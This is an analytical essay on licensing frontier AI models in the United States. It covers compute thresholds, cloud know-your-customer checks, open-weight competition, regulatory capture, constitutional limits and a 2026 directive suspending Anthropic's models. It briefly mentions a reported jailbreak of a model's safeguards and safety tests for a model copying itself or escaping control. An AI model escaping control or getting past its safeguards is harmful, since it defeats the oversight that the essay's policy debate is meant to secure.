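MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress that anyone defends. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. The estimate is based on how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to train a model to a given level of ability falls. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The comparison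 between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 has the same weakness. Still, if an inefficient company is the first to build a dangerous model, its rivals will be able to match it with far less compute very soon.

Small developers may gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. This makes people with a few chips at home less of a concern, but a company with 10^24 FLOP is easily large enough to benefit. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the results for real models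 are extrapolations.

The same arithmetic shows how long a compute threshold would hold back unlicensed developers. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with F operations, and the law covers every model above T, other developers can reach that ability without a licence after log(F/T)/log(r) years, where r is the factor by which methods improve each year. If F is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and T is 10^26, the delay is about 18 months when methods improve threefold a year and about 8 months when they improve tenfold. Across Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for r, the delay runs from 28 months down to 5.

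Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would lengthen the delay to about three and a half years at the rate of 3, or 20 months at the rate of 10. The agency would then have to license about twice as many models, according to the forecasts for the end of 2028. It could also lower the threshold every year to keep up, but at the rate of 10 it would reach 10^23 after three years. The agency would then be licensing models as small as Falcon, which would make Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about surveillance look reasonable.

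### The cost of being first

The most capable models, however, keep getting more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. A licence meant only for the leading developers would therefore still apply to a few very visible companies.

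Pilz and colleagues explain how training can become both cheaper and more expensive. Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training a model and another spends $10 million. A better training method lets the smaller company build what only the larger one could build before, which they call the access effect. The larger company can use the same method to build an even better model, which they call the performance effect. As long as extra performance is useful, the biggest spenders will usually be the first to encounter new abilities, including dangerous ones.

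The government then has some time before malicious actors get the same ability. Pilz and colleagues call this the critical period, and want large developers to test their models and share the results so that governments can use this time. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the gap an "adaptation buffer", during which a government could help power companies improve their cybersecurity, screen orders for synthetic DNA or pay for new vaccines.

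Toner thinks it matters whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed level of ability. Officials can track how close companies are to human-level AI by watching the few largest training runs. But to stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, they have to restrict the same level of ability for ever, even as it becomes cheaper every year. She compares this to nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. For misuse, she would therefore delay the spread of an ability only to gain time for defences.

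Several people who helped make the case for licensing hold a similar view. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, including Anderljung and Heim, say that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want society to prepare for the systems that spread anyway.

A licence that will eventually fail may still be worth having if the purpose is to gain time. A development licence would give the government notice before training began, which could add months of warning. A deployment licence would stop a developer from ending the buffer on the first day by publishing the weights. But a duty to test and report would provide much of the same warning without giving the government a veto, so the case for a veto depends largely on how likely a developer is to release a model it knows is dangerous.

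The defences also need to be ready in time. A software company might fix a new flaw in weeks, but many hospitals and water utilities would need years to replace their old systems. Toner admits that her approach could fail if progress is very fast or several threats arrive together. She doesn't think it would help much against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to those. Pilz and colleagues add that a better model is not always a good defence, since even a very capable model might not find the cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

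Dangerous abilities may also appear outside the biggest models. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained with only about 10^20 FLOP. A licensing requirement that starts at 10^26 FLOP would not cover specialised biological models of that kind.

### Checking licences at the data centre

To enforce a development licence, the government has to notice large training runs while they are still going on. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan, then at Harvard's Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim propose "know-your-customer" rules for cloud companies that rent out AI chips. These would be similar to the rules that make banks verify who their clients are and report suspicious ones.

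Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a start-up wants to rent 20,000 A100 chips for six months, which is about enough to reach it. Customers normally have to negotiate an order this large with a sales team, so the cloud company hears about it in advance. The company asks for the start-up's registration papers, the names of its directors and owners, and the purpose of the work, then checks the answers against public registers and sanctions lists. It tells the government if the start-up fits a high-risk profile, for instance because nobody can explain where its money comes from. Under a licensing law, it would also ask to see the development licence.

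The cloud company already bills by the chip-hour, so it can keep a running total of the customer's FLOP without looking at any data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this start-up would reach after about 13 and 21 weeks. If the start-up reached the threshold without passing the checks, the cloud company would cut it off. Cloud access can be withdrawn at any moment, unlike a chip that a government has allowed somebody to buy.

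The scheme has several gaps, most of which Egan and Heim discuss:

- A customer could split the work. If the start-up rented from five cloud companies, each would see only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to trigger the 50% warning. Bank customers used the same trick to stay below the $10,000 limit for reporting transactions. Cloud companies could compare records, if competition law allowed it, and dividing a training run between distant data centres is technically difficult.
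- A customer could hide behind a shell company. American banks have had this problem for years.
- Google, Microsoft and other large companies can train models on their own chips. The law would have to make them report on themselves, although they are at least easy to find.
- A cloud company often can't tell whether a customer is training a model or merely using one. Some offer services that make it technically impossible for them to look.
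- Someone who downloads or steals a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. The scheme covers only training.
- A developer could rent chips in a country without such rules.

Banking also shows that rules like these do little until regulators enforce them. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be far cheaper because it would affect few customers, but that holds only while the threshold stays high.

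In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett describes what it would take to close the gaps. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track each new chip from the factory and let rival countries verify the results. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks that without this restriction, they could hold back AI for only a few months.

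Barnett supports restraint, but he largely agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the effect of falling training costs. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he writes, controlling compute would probably become infeasible. He concludes that governments should act soon, while chips are still concentrated in a few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put their effort into defences instead. They disagree mainly about whether the danger justifies such intrusive controls. Most licensing proposals call for much less than Barnett does, so they would hold back unlicensed developers for much less time.

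### Open-weight and foreign models

An American licence could stop an American company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Epoch AI calculated in *The Epoch Brief* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It found that the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and had widened slightly since October 2025.

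The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private tests that developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. But newer open models have come out since the May measurement. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Four to eight months seems a reasonable summary of the lag, though it could be quite different for a particular dangerous ability.

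Foreign developers may also gain customers when the American government restricts a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, and the next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the timing a deliberate response. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order can have influenced only the launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so this rise is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

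A licensing agency could restrict foreign models somewhat by forbidding American cloud companies to host unlicensed ones. This would keep those models out of many commercial products, but it would not remove them from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

If an AI agency took six to ten months over each decision, as the FDA does, an open-weight model of similar ability could be available before an American model got its licence, and defenders might still be waiting for the American one. Holding back American models might also delay the open-weight ones, because some foreign developers probably train on American models' answers. Nobody has measured how large that delay would be.

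A national licence would work better against dangers that arise inside a developer's own buildings than against misuse. The government can require an American company to protect its weights better against theft and to adopt safeguards against its engineers losing control of a model during training, whatever other countries do. But a criminal could still misuse a model from another country.

An agreement with China would make licensing to prevent misuse more effective, and China already reviews AI before release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every AI service offered to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file with the national internet regulator, and more than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025. This weakens the claim that licensing would slow down only the United States. But the Chinese rules also control political content, and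 they have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing powerful models that anyone in the world can download.

Egan and Heim suggest starting with allies and building an organisation like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. That threat is probably weakest against China, which has discouraged its companies from buying an American chip that is better than any they can get at home.

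## Would licensing protect incumbents and capture the regulator?

Even if a licensing law did little to stop criminals and foreign developers, it would bind law-abiding American companies, and critics fear that it would help the biggest of them. They often conflate two claims. One is that the cost of a licence would keep new companies out of the market. The other is regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public.

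Licensing could protect incumbents without the regulator being captured, or the reverse. An honest agency could keep rivals out by requiring expensive tests from every applicant, while a captured one could approve whatever companies sent it, which would be bad for safety but cheap for newcomers. People confuse the two partly because of a theory the economist George Stigler published in 1971, in which established companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to shut out competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), say that most people who discuss AI policy use the word "capture" only in this sense. Research since Stigler also counts weak regulation as capture if companies brought it about at the public's expense.

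To support the claim about costs, a critic would have to show that capable companies gave up or postponed projects because of the licence. Counting the companies in the market isn't enough, because the price of training already keeps most companies out. For the claim about capture, Wei and colleagues would want evidence of both a policy that harms the public interest and the industry influence that produced it. For example, it would count as capture if developers' lobbying led an agency to drop a test that its own scientists thought necessary. A meeting between a lobbyist and an official would not be enough, and neither would a mistake the agency made without industry influence. No American agency yet issues licences for frontier models, so the evidence for both claims comes from other industries and from lobbying over proposed laws.

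### The price of an application

Guha and colleagues think the burdens of licensing could be prohibitive for smaller developers, and they cite studies of drugs and medical devices. One put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion, using data on 63 of the 355 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Another found that the makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. But the cost estimate covers all research and development, so it doesn't show how much companies spent because of the FDA and how much they would have spent anyway to find a drug that worked.

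The evidence on occupational licensing is more mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations, but studies of health care found that service improved when states began to license previously unlicensed work. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that quality improves less and less as requirements get stricter. If AI licensing followed this pattern, the first few requirements would provide most of the safety, and later ones would mainly add to the cost. But the comparison is loose, because an occupation has thousands of small entrants and frontier AI has a handful of very large ones.

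The cost of applying for a license could deter small developers more than large ones. Suppose a complete application costs $10 million, including the tests, the lawyers and the extra security. That would be 1% of the budget of a $1 billion project, which the developer would hardly notice, but half the budget of a $20 million project, which might then never start.

If the law covers only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, a developer that spends less doesn't have to apply for a license. It even gains slightly, because its largest rivals have a cost that it avoids. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the idea of building regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

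A compute threshold gives less protection, and the protection weakens over time. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so the invented application would add 14% to the cost. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same run will cost about $25 million after three years, and the application will add 40%. If the agency left its threshold unchanged, the application cost would fall on smaller and smaller companies. The cost objection applies most strongly to Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, which would cover many more small firms.

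Exempting small companies from licensing would spare them the expense, but it would also exempt any influential models they release. Guha and colleagues discuss a Senate bill by Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would require licences only from companies with large numbers of users. They point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can launch a very influential model before it has much of a market.

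Waiting for a decision may cost more than the application itself. An established developer can go on selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up without a product has to pay its staff and rent with no income. If it spends $15 million a month, again an invented figure, a six-month wait costs it $90 million, nine times as much as the application. Investors may also hesitate to fund a company that cannot say when it will be allowed to sell anything.

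### What a few suppliers could do

In their 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing could make AI more dangerous by leaving only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They worry first about security. When they wrote, thousands of applications already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so anyone who found a flaw in that model could exploit it in all of them.

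A shared model can also repeat a mistake about the same person. Suppose five employers use five different programs to screen applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 40% of the good ones. If the errors are independent, only about 1% of good applicants (0.4^5) are rejected by all five employers. If the employers all use one program, and it gives each applicant the same result every time, 40% of good applicants are rejected by all five.

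Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about speech. Each developer decides what its chatbot will and won't discuss, so if most people use a few chatbots, those decisions could come to define which opinions are acceptable. The opinions chatbots express could also change people's views on a massive scale, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that found some evidence of this effect. Their last worry is regulatory capture. They see the lobbying for licences as an example, and they expect licensed companies to dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

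The first four harms depend on how many different models people use, and it isn't clear that licensing would change that number much. Thousands of developers chose GPT-3.5 without any law requiring it. A company could also sell its own screening program without a frontier licence if the program was small enough. The essay also leaves out an advantage of a shared model, that its developer can correct a flaw for all customers at once. The argument is stronger if the agency stops companies from publishing model weights, because independent developers would then lose the cheapest alternative to buying access from a large company.

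Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the 2023 white paper and then attacked it. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reasons roughly as follows:

- Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they could guarantee it of a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
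- The developer's own staff still have the full model. They can do far more with it than customers can, including building the next model faster.
- If AI becomes extremely powerful, the companies with full access may become more powerful than any state. Everyone else who wants power will try to steal the models, or to get a job with the companies and government departments that control them.
- Licensing makes this worse, because a newcomer needs permission to build anything as good as the best existing models. The board that gives permission would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

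Much of this could happen without licensing. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself although no law required it to, and Howard himself says that Google's data, chips and data centres help concentrate the industry. Licensing would matter most when a company wanted to publish a powerful model and the agency refused. Howard thinks publication would usually make people safer, because most people are not malicious and security experts everywhere could use the full model to find and fix weaknesses. Guha and colleagues make the milder point that licensing may make it harder for users to expose a model's faults.

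Howard's conclusion depends on defenders acting as quickly as attackers. They may be able to do so when the threat is a flaw in a web browser, but this is doubtful for a new pathogen, where one attacker may need to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. If AI is as powerful as Howard supposes, it could be very dangerous either under the sole control of a small group or with unrestricted public access, and he takes the first danger much more seriously than the second.

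### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing would be hard to enforce because developers can easily train models without permission. This seems to contradict their argument about concentration, since a licence protects the companies that have one only if the government can keep unlicensed competitors out.

The contradiction mostly disappears if different people respond to the law differently. A start-up needs investors, a cloud provider and business customers, all of whom would want to see its licence. A criminal who has stolen a model needs none of these, so the law could stop the start-up without stopping the criminal. Kapoor and Narayanan's worries about job applicants and public opinion concern products that law-abiding companies sell, so those harms could occur even if the police never caught anyone.

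Still, each argument weakens the other. Suppose 20 companies could build a certain dangerous model, and a licensing law deters 16 of them while four go ahead illegally or abroad. The law has reduced competition, but it has also cut the number of companies from which the model could leak by 80%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the source of the danger. The law has removed most of the danger if it comes mainly from careless developers, but much less if it comes from malicious ones, because those are probably the four that went ahead.

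Kapoor and Narayanan now expect open-weight models to match a new ability within months. If they are right, a licensed company's advantage at any particular level of ability would also last only months, and the company would have to stay at the frontier to keep its protection. Critics can reasonably say that licensing would somewhat harm competition and do little to stop criminals, but they can't claim both that it would create a lasting monopoly and that anyone could ignore it.

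### Whom the agency would listen to

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. AI has all three. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and many of those people work for the dominant companies. An agency that only collected reports would also have this problem, but companies would have more to gain from capturing a licensing agency, because it could keep a competitor's product off the market.

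Established members of a trade have influenced licensing before. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by American doctors to a higher chance that a state will require licences for health-care occupations. They also write that when states introduced licences in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, unions and professional schools with racist admission policies controlled the training. By one account, the combination sharply reduced the number of African Americans in those occupations.

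Pressure on the regulator could also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, warns that AI threatens the income of schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, all well-established interests. A doctors' association, for instance, might persuade the agency to refuse a licence to any model that gives medical advice. That would hurt OpenAI as much as a start-up, which is nearly the opposite of what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

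Wei and colleagues tried to find out what AI companies want from regulation and how they pursue it. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei, a fellow at RAND, held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. He spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, to academics and other researchers, and to people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts who worked on policy in the EU or the UK. He did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. RAND is not neutral on licensing, since its chief executive had asked Congress for it the year before.

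Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against their competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One doubter was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other thought that companies had no reason to defend a market where they had not yet succeeded commercially, an argument that was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

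Wei showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The table gives the six that came up most often, with remedies that Wei and colleagues suggest.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States its race with China | Bring in outside groups before officials draft a proposal |
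| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners | Make companies disclose meetings and spending, though most experts doubted this would be enough |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for university laboratories and supplying their computing power | Independent funding and access to computing |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models | Require reports and check them |
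| Status | 7 | Claiming that only engineers who build AI understand its risks | Hire officials from varied backgrounds, though many experts saw no real cure |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | More transparency and stronger civil society groups |

These numbers measure what experts thought important when given a list, not how often companies got their way. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and no agency was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time. The lobbying itself is better documented. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of the lobbyists counted in 2023.

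In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in news articles published around large international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and likens the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Journalists report the attempts they notice, so the study is better evidence of the variety of methods than of how well they work.

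If the experts were right, a licensing agency would be more likely to be lenient with the leading developers than to burden all developers. Several of them complained that companies' voluntary safety policies were already setting the agenda for regulation. An agency with no standards of its own might well adopt one of these policies as its requirement. The company that wrote it would pass at little extra cost, while a newcomer would have to build the same procedures from scratch, so the cost claim and the capture claim would both be true. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

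Capture would be hard to prove even after it happened. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, and researchers found that the agency might have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. Drug companies gained from the change, but so did patients waiting for treatment. An AI agency that sped up its decisions would face the same suspicion of capture, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether the suspicion was justified.

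### What the safeguards would cost

Besides subsidies, independent experts and waiting periods for departing officials, Anderljung and colleagues suggested moving officials between jobs within the agency and involving many different interest groups in writing the rules.

Subsidies could reduce what small firms pay to apply. If the government paid $9 million of the hypothetical $10 million, the cost to the $20 million project would fall from half its budget to 5%. The subsidies would cost the government little as long as few small firms needed a licence. But they wouldn't cover the start-up's payroll while it waited for a decision, so the agency would also have to decide quickly, which would take more reviewers.

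Waiting periods make it harder to find those reviewers, because a machine-learning expert may turn down a government job that rules out the best-paid work afterwards. But without waiting periods, companies will compete for the officials who know the agency best. One expert expected AI's revolving door to approach the scale of the defence industry's, because one line of a regulation could decide whether a company survived. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. Wei and colleagues would tighten the ethics rules and make government jobs more attractive, and they accept that an agency needs some people who have worked in the industry.

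Independent experts may also be scarce. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. It also criticises a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research. A small research grant years ago need not bias an expert's judgement of a model, and an agency that excluded everyone who had ever received one would have few experts left. It would probably have to settle for requiring full disclosure and keeping experts out of decisions about their own funders. Public money for university computing would reduce the problem, but slowly.

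Jess Whittlestone, one of the white paper's six lead authors, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In the think tank's *Paper launch*, she accepts that critics have reasonably called licensing anti-competitive, but still thinks some form of it will probably be needed. She would combine it with competition rules against abuses of market power and with wide access to low-risk models. A competition authority could, for example, stop a licensed developer from cutting off customers who had begun to compete with it, but could do much less for a company that had never managed to get a licence.

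Whittlestone would also keep developers liable for some kinds of harm even if they had met every licence condition, so that the conditions don't become a box-ticking exercise. This would also protect somewhat against capture, because a court could still order a developer to pay for harm done by a model that a friendly agency had approved. Like any liability rule, this one would help least after a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

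## By what legal authority can a government block a model, and what happened in June 2026?

A developer that suspects a licensing agency of favouring its rivals can sue. An American court would then ask whether the agency had followed its statute, and whether the statute was constitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) try to predict how courts would rule. Alex Mark worked at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, and Aaron Scher at MIRI, so they start out sympathetic to strong controls. They think approval regulation could survive in court if Congress drafts it with the likely lawsuits in mind.

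### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. A deployment licence might be a prior restraint, since the developer can't release its model until an official agrees. This matters only if the model or its output counts as speech.

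The closest precedent concerns an export licence. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project, but federal law treated encryption software as a military item that needed a licence. A district court agreed with him that the program was speech. The appeals court was more cautious and distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open.

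Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the weights exist to tell a machine what to do with an input. Engineers do read and learn from the code others write to train and run a model, so the First Amendment probably protects that code. On this view, the government could more easily stop a developer from publishing a model's weights than from publishing a paper about how it trained the model. A court could disagree, since developers publish weights partly so that other researchers can study them.

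A chatbot probably has no speech rights, but its users do. Someone who writes a leaflet with a model's help is still speaking, and other people have a right to read the leaflet. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. So a licence condition that limits what a model will write could restrict its users' speech, even if the model's weights have no protection.

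The difficulty of defending such a condition in court depends on what the agency tests. If the agency refuses a licence because a model tries to copy itself to another computer, the condition looks like a rule about conduct, and the government would only have to show that it is substantially related to an important interest. If the agency refuses because the model explains how to make a virus more contagious, a court may treat the condition as a rule about the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

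Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons might survive the stricter standard of review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect some judges to find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative by comparison. But tests for that risk mostly look at a model's behaviour, so the government might face the easier standard when it regulates that risk.

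Critics could reply that the distinction between speech and conduct hardly works for a system that acts by producing text. They could also point out that training a model to pass a safety test can unintentionally change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics.

A licensing system that restricts speech also needs procedural safeguards, unless a court finds it content-neutral. The agency must have clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

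That last safeguard fits badly with most of the licensing proposals, which put the burden of proof on the developer. Mark and Scher want developers to make a safety case and the government to justify each refusal, but they don't explain how the two requirements fit together. Perhaps the developer would supply the evidence, and the agency, if sued, would have to show why a particular gap in that evidence was serious enough to keep the model off the market. The requirement for clear standards also fits badly with at least one proposal, that of Schuett and colleagues, who would start with broad principles.

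The government would have a much harder time keeping AI research secret. Barnett's proposal to restrict research on more efficient training might lead to what lawyers call a classic prior restraint. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

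### How quickly an agency could make rules

No existing agency could start licensing models on its own authority. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to other fuels. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

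President Biden's AI order relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers to report large training runs. Mark and Scher doubt that a president could use the Act for licensing, because Congress passed it to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

An agency with a proper statute would still have to write rules. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. Complex rules may need a 180-day comment period. The agency must also get approval before putting a standard set of questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher give the total time for this approval as 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

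Salvador estimates that the best models are out of date within about a year, so a rule could easily come too late for the models that prompted it. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Mark and Scher urge Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. Rules on military and foreign affairs are already exempt, as are rules that the agency has good cause to issue at once. Courts have accepted the good-cause argument for a 2003 rule on pilots who might be security risks. But a district court blocked the government's Covid mask rule for travellers, partly because officials had misused that exception.

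Skipping public comment also puts small developers and outside scientists at a disadvantage. They often learn what an agency is planning from the published draft, while companies with lobbyists will probably find out anyway.

Even an exempted agency would have to explain its criteria, support them with evidence and apply them consistently. An agency that refused a licence because of METR's time horizon, for instance, would have to defend both the limit it chose and how it scored attempts to cheat.

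### What a refused applicant is owed

Before the government takes away something people are entitled to, it must give them fair procedure, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Whether a developer gets these protections therefore depends largely on when it becomes entitled to its licence.

In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because he had no claim to the job beyond that year. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. A developer that loses its licence is in the driver's position, while a first-time applicant is closer to the lecturer's, although it may argue that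 the money already spent on the model gives it a claim.

Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless the agency renews them, so that no developer gains a permanent entitlement. The approvals Salvador proposes would not need regular renewal, so revoking one would probably require more procedure. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as courts have allowed when officials seized diseased food.

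A company could also claim that officials had singled it out. In the leading case, a village demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked similar owners for 15 feet. The Supreme Court sided with her. But a company must show that the government had no rational basis for treating it differently, and Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to defeat a licensing decision.

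### An order that disclaimed licensing

In June 2026 the government began to restrict frontier models without any such statute. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the background was Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when a model was capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them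 with other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause adds that the order does not affect departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department therefore remained free to use its powers over exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, notes that the order does not itself define which models it covers. It also warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

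### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5, the toned-down version for ordinary customers, and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

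The two sides disagreed about why the government had acted. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that made a cyberweapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the directive as a last resort.

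Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic also said it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and others before the launch. Outsiders have no good way to judge between these accounts without the evidence that officials relied on.

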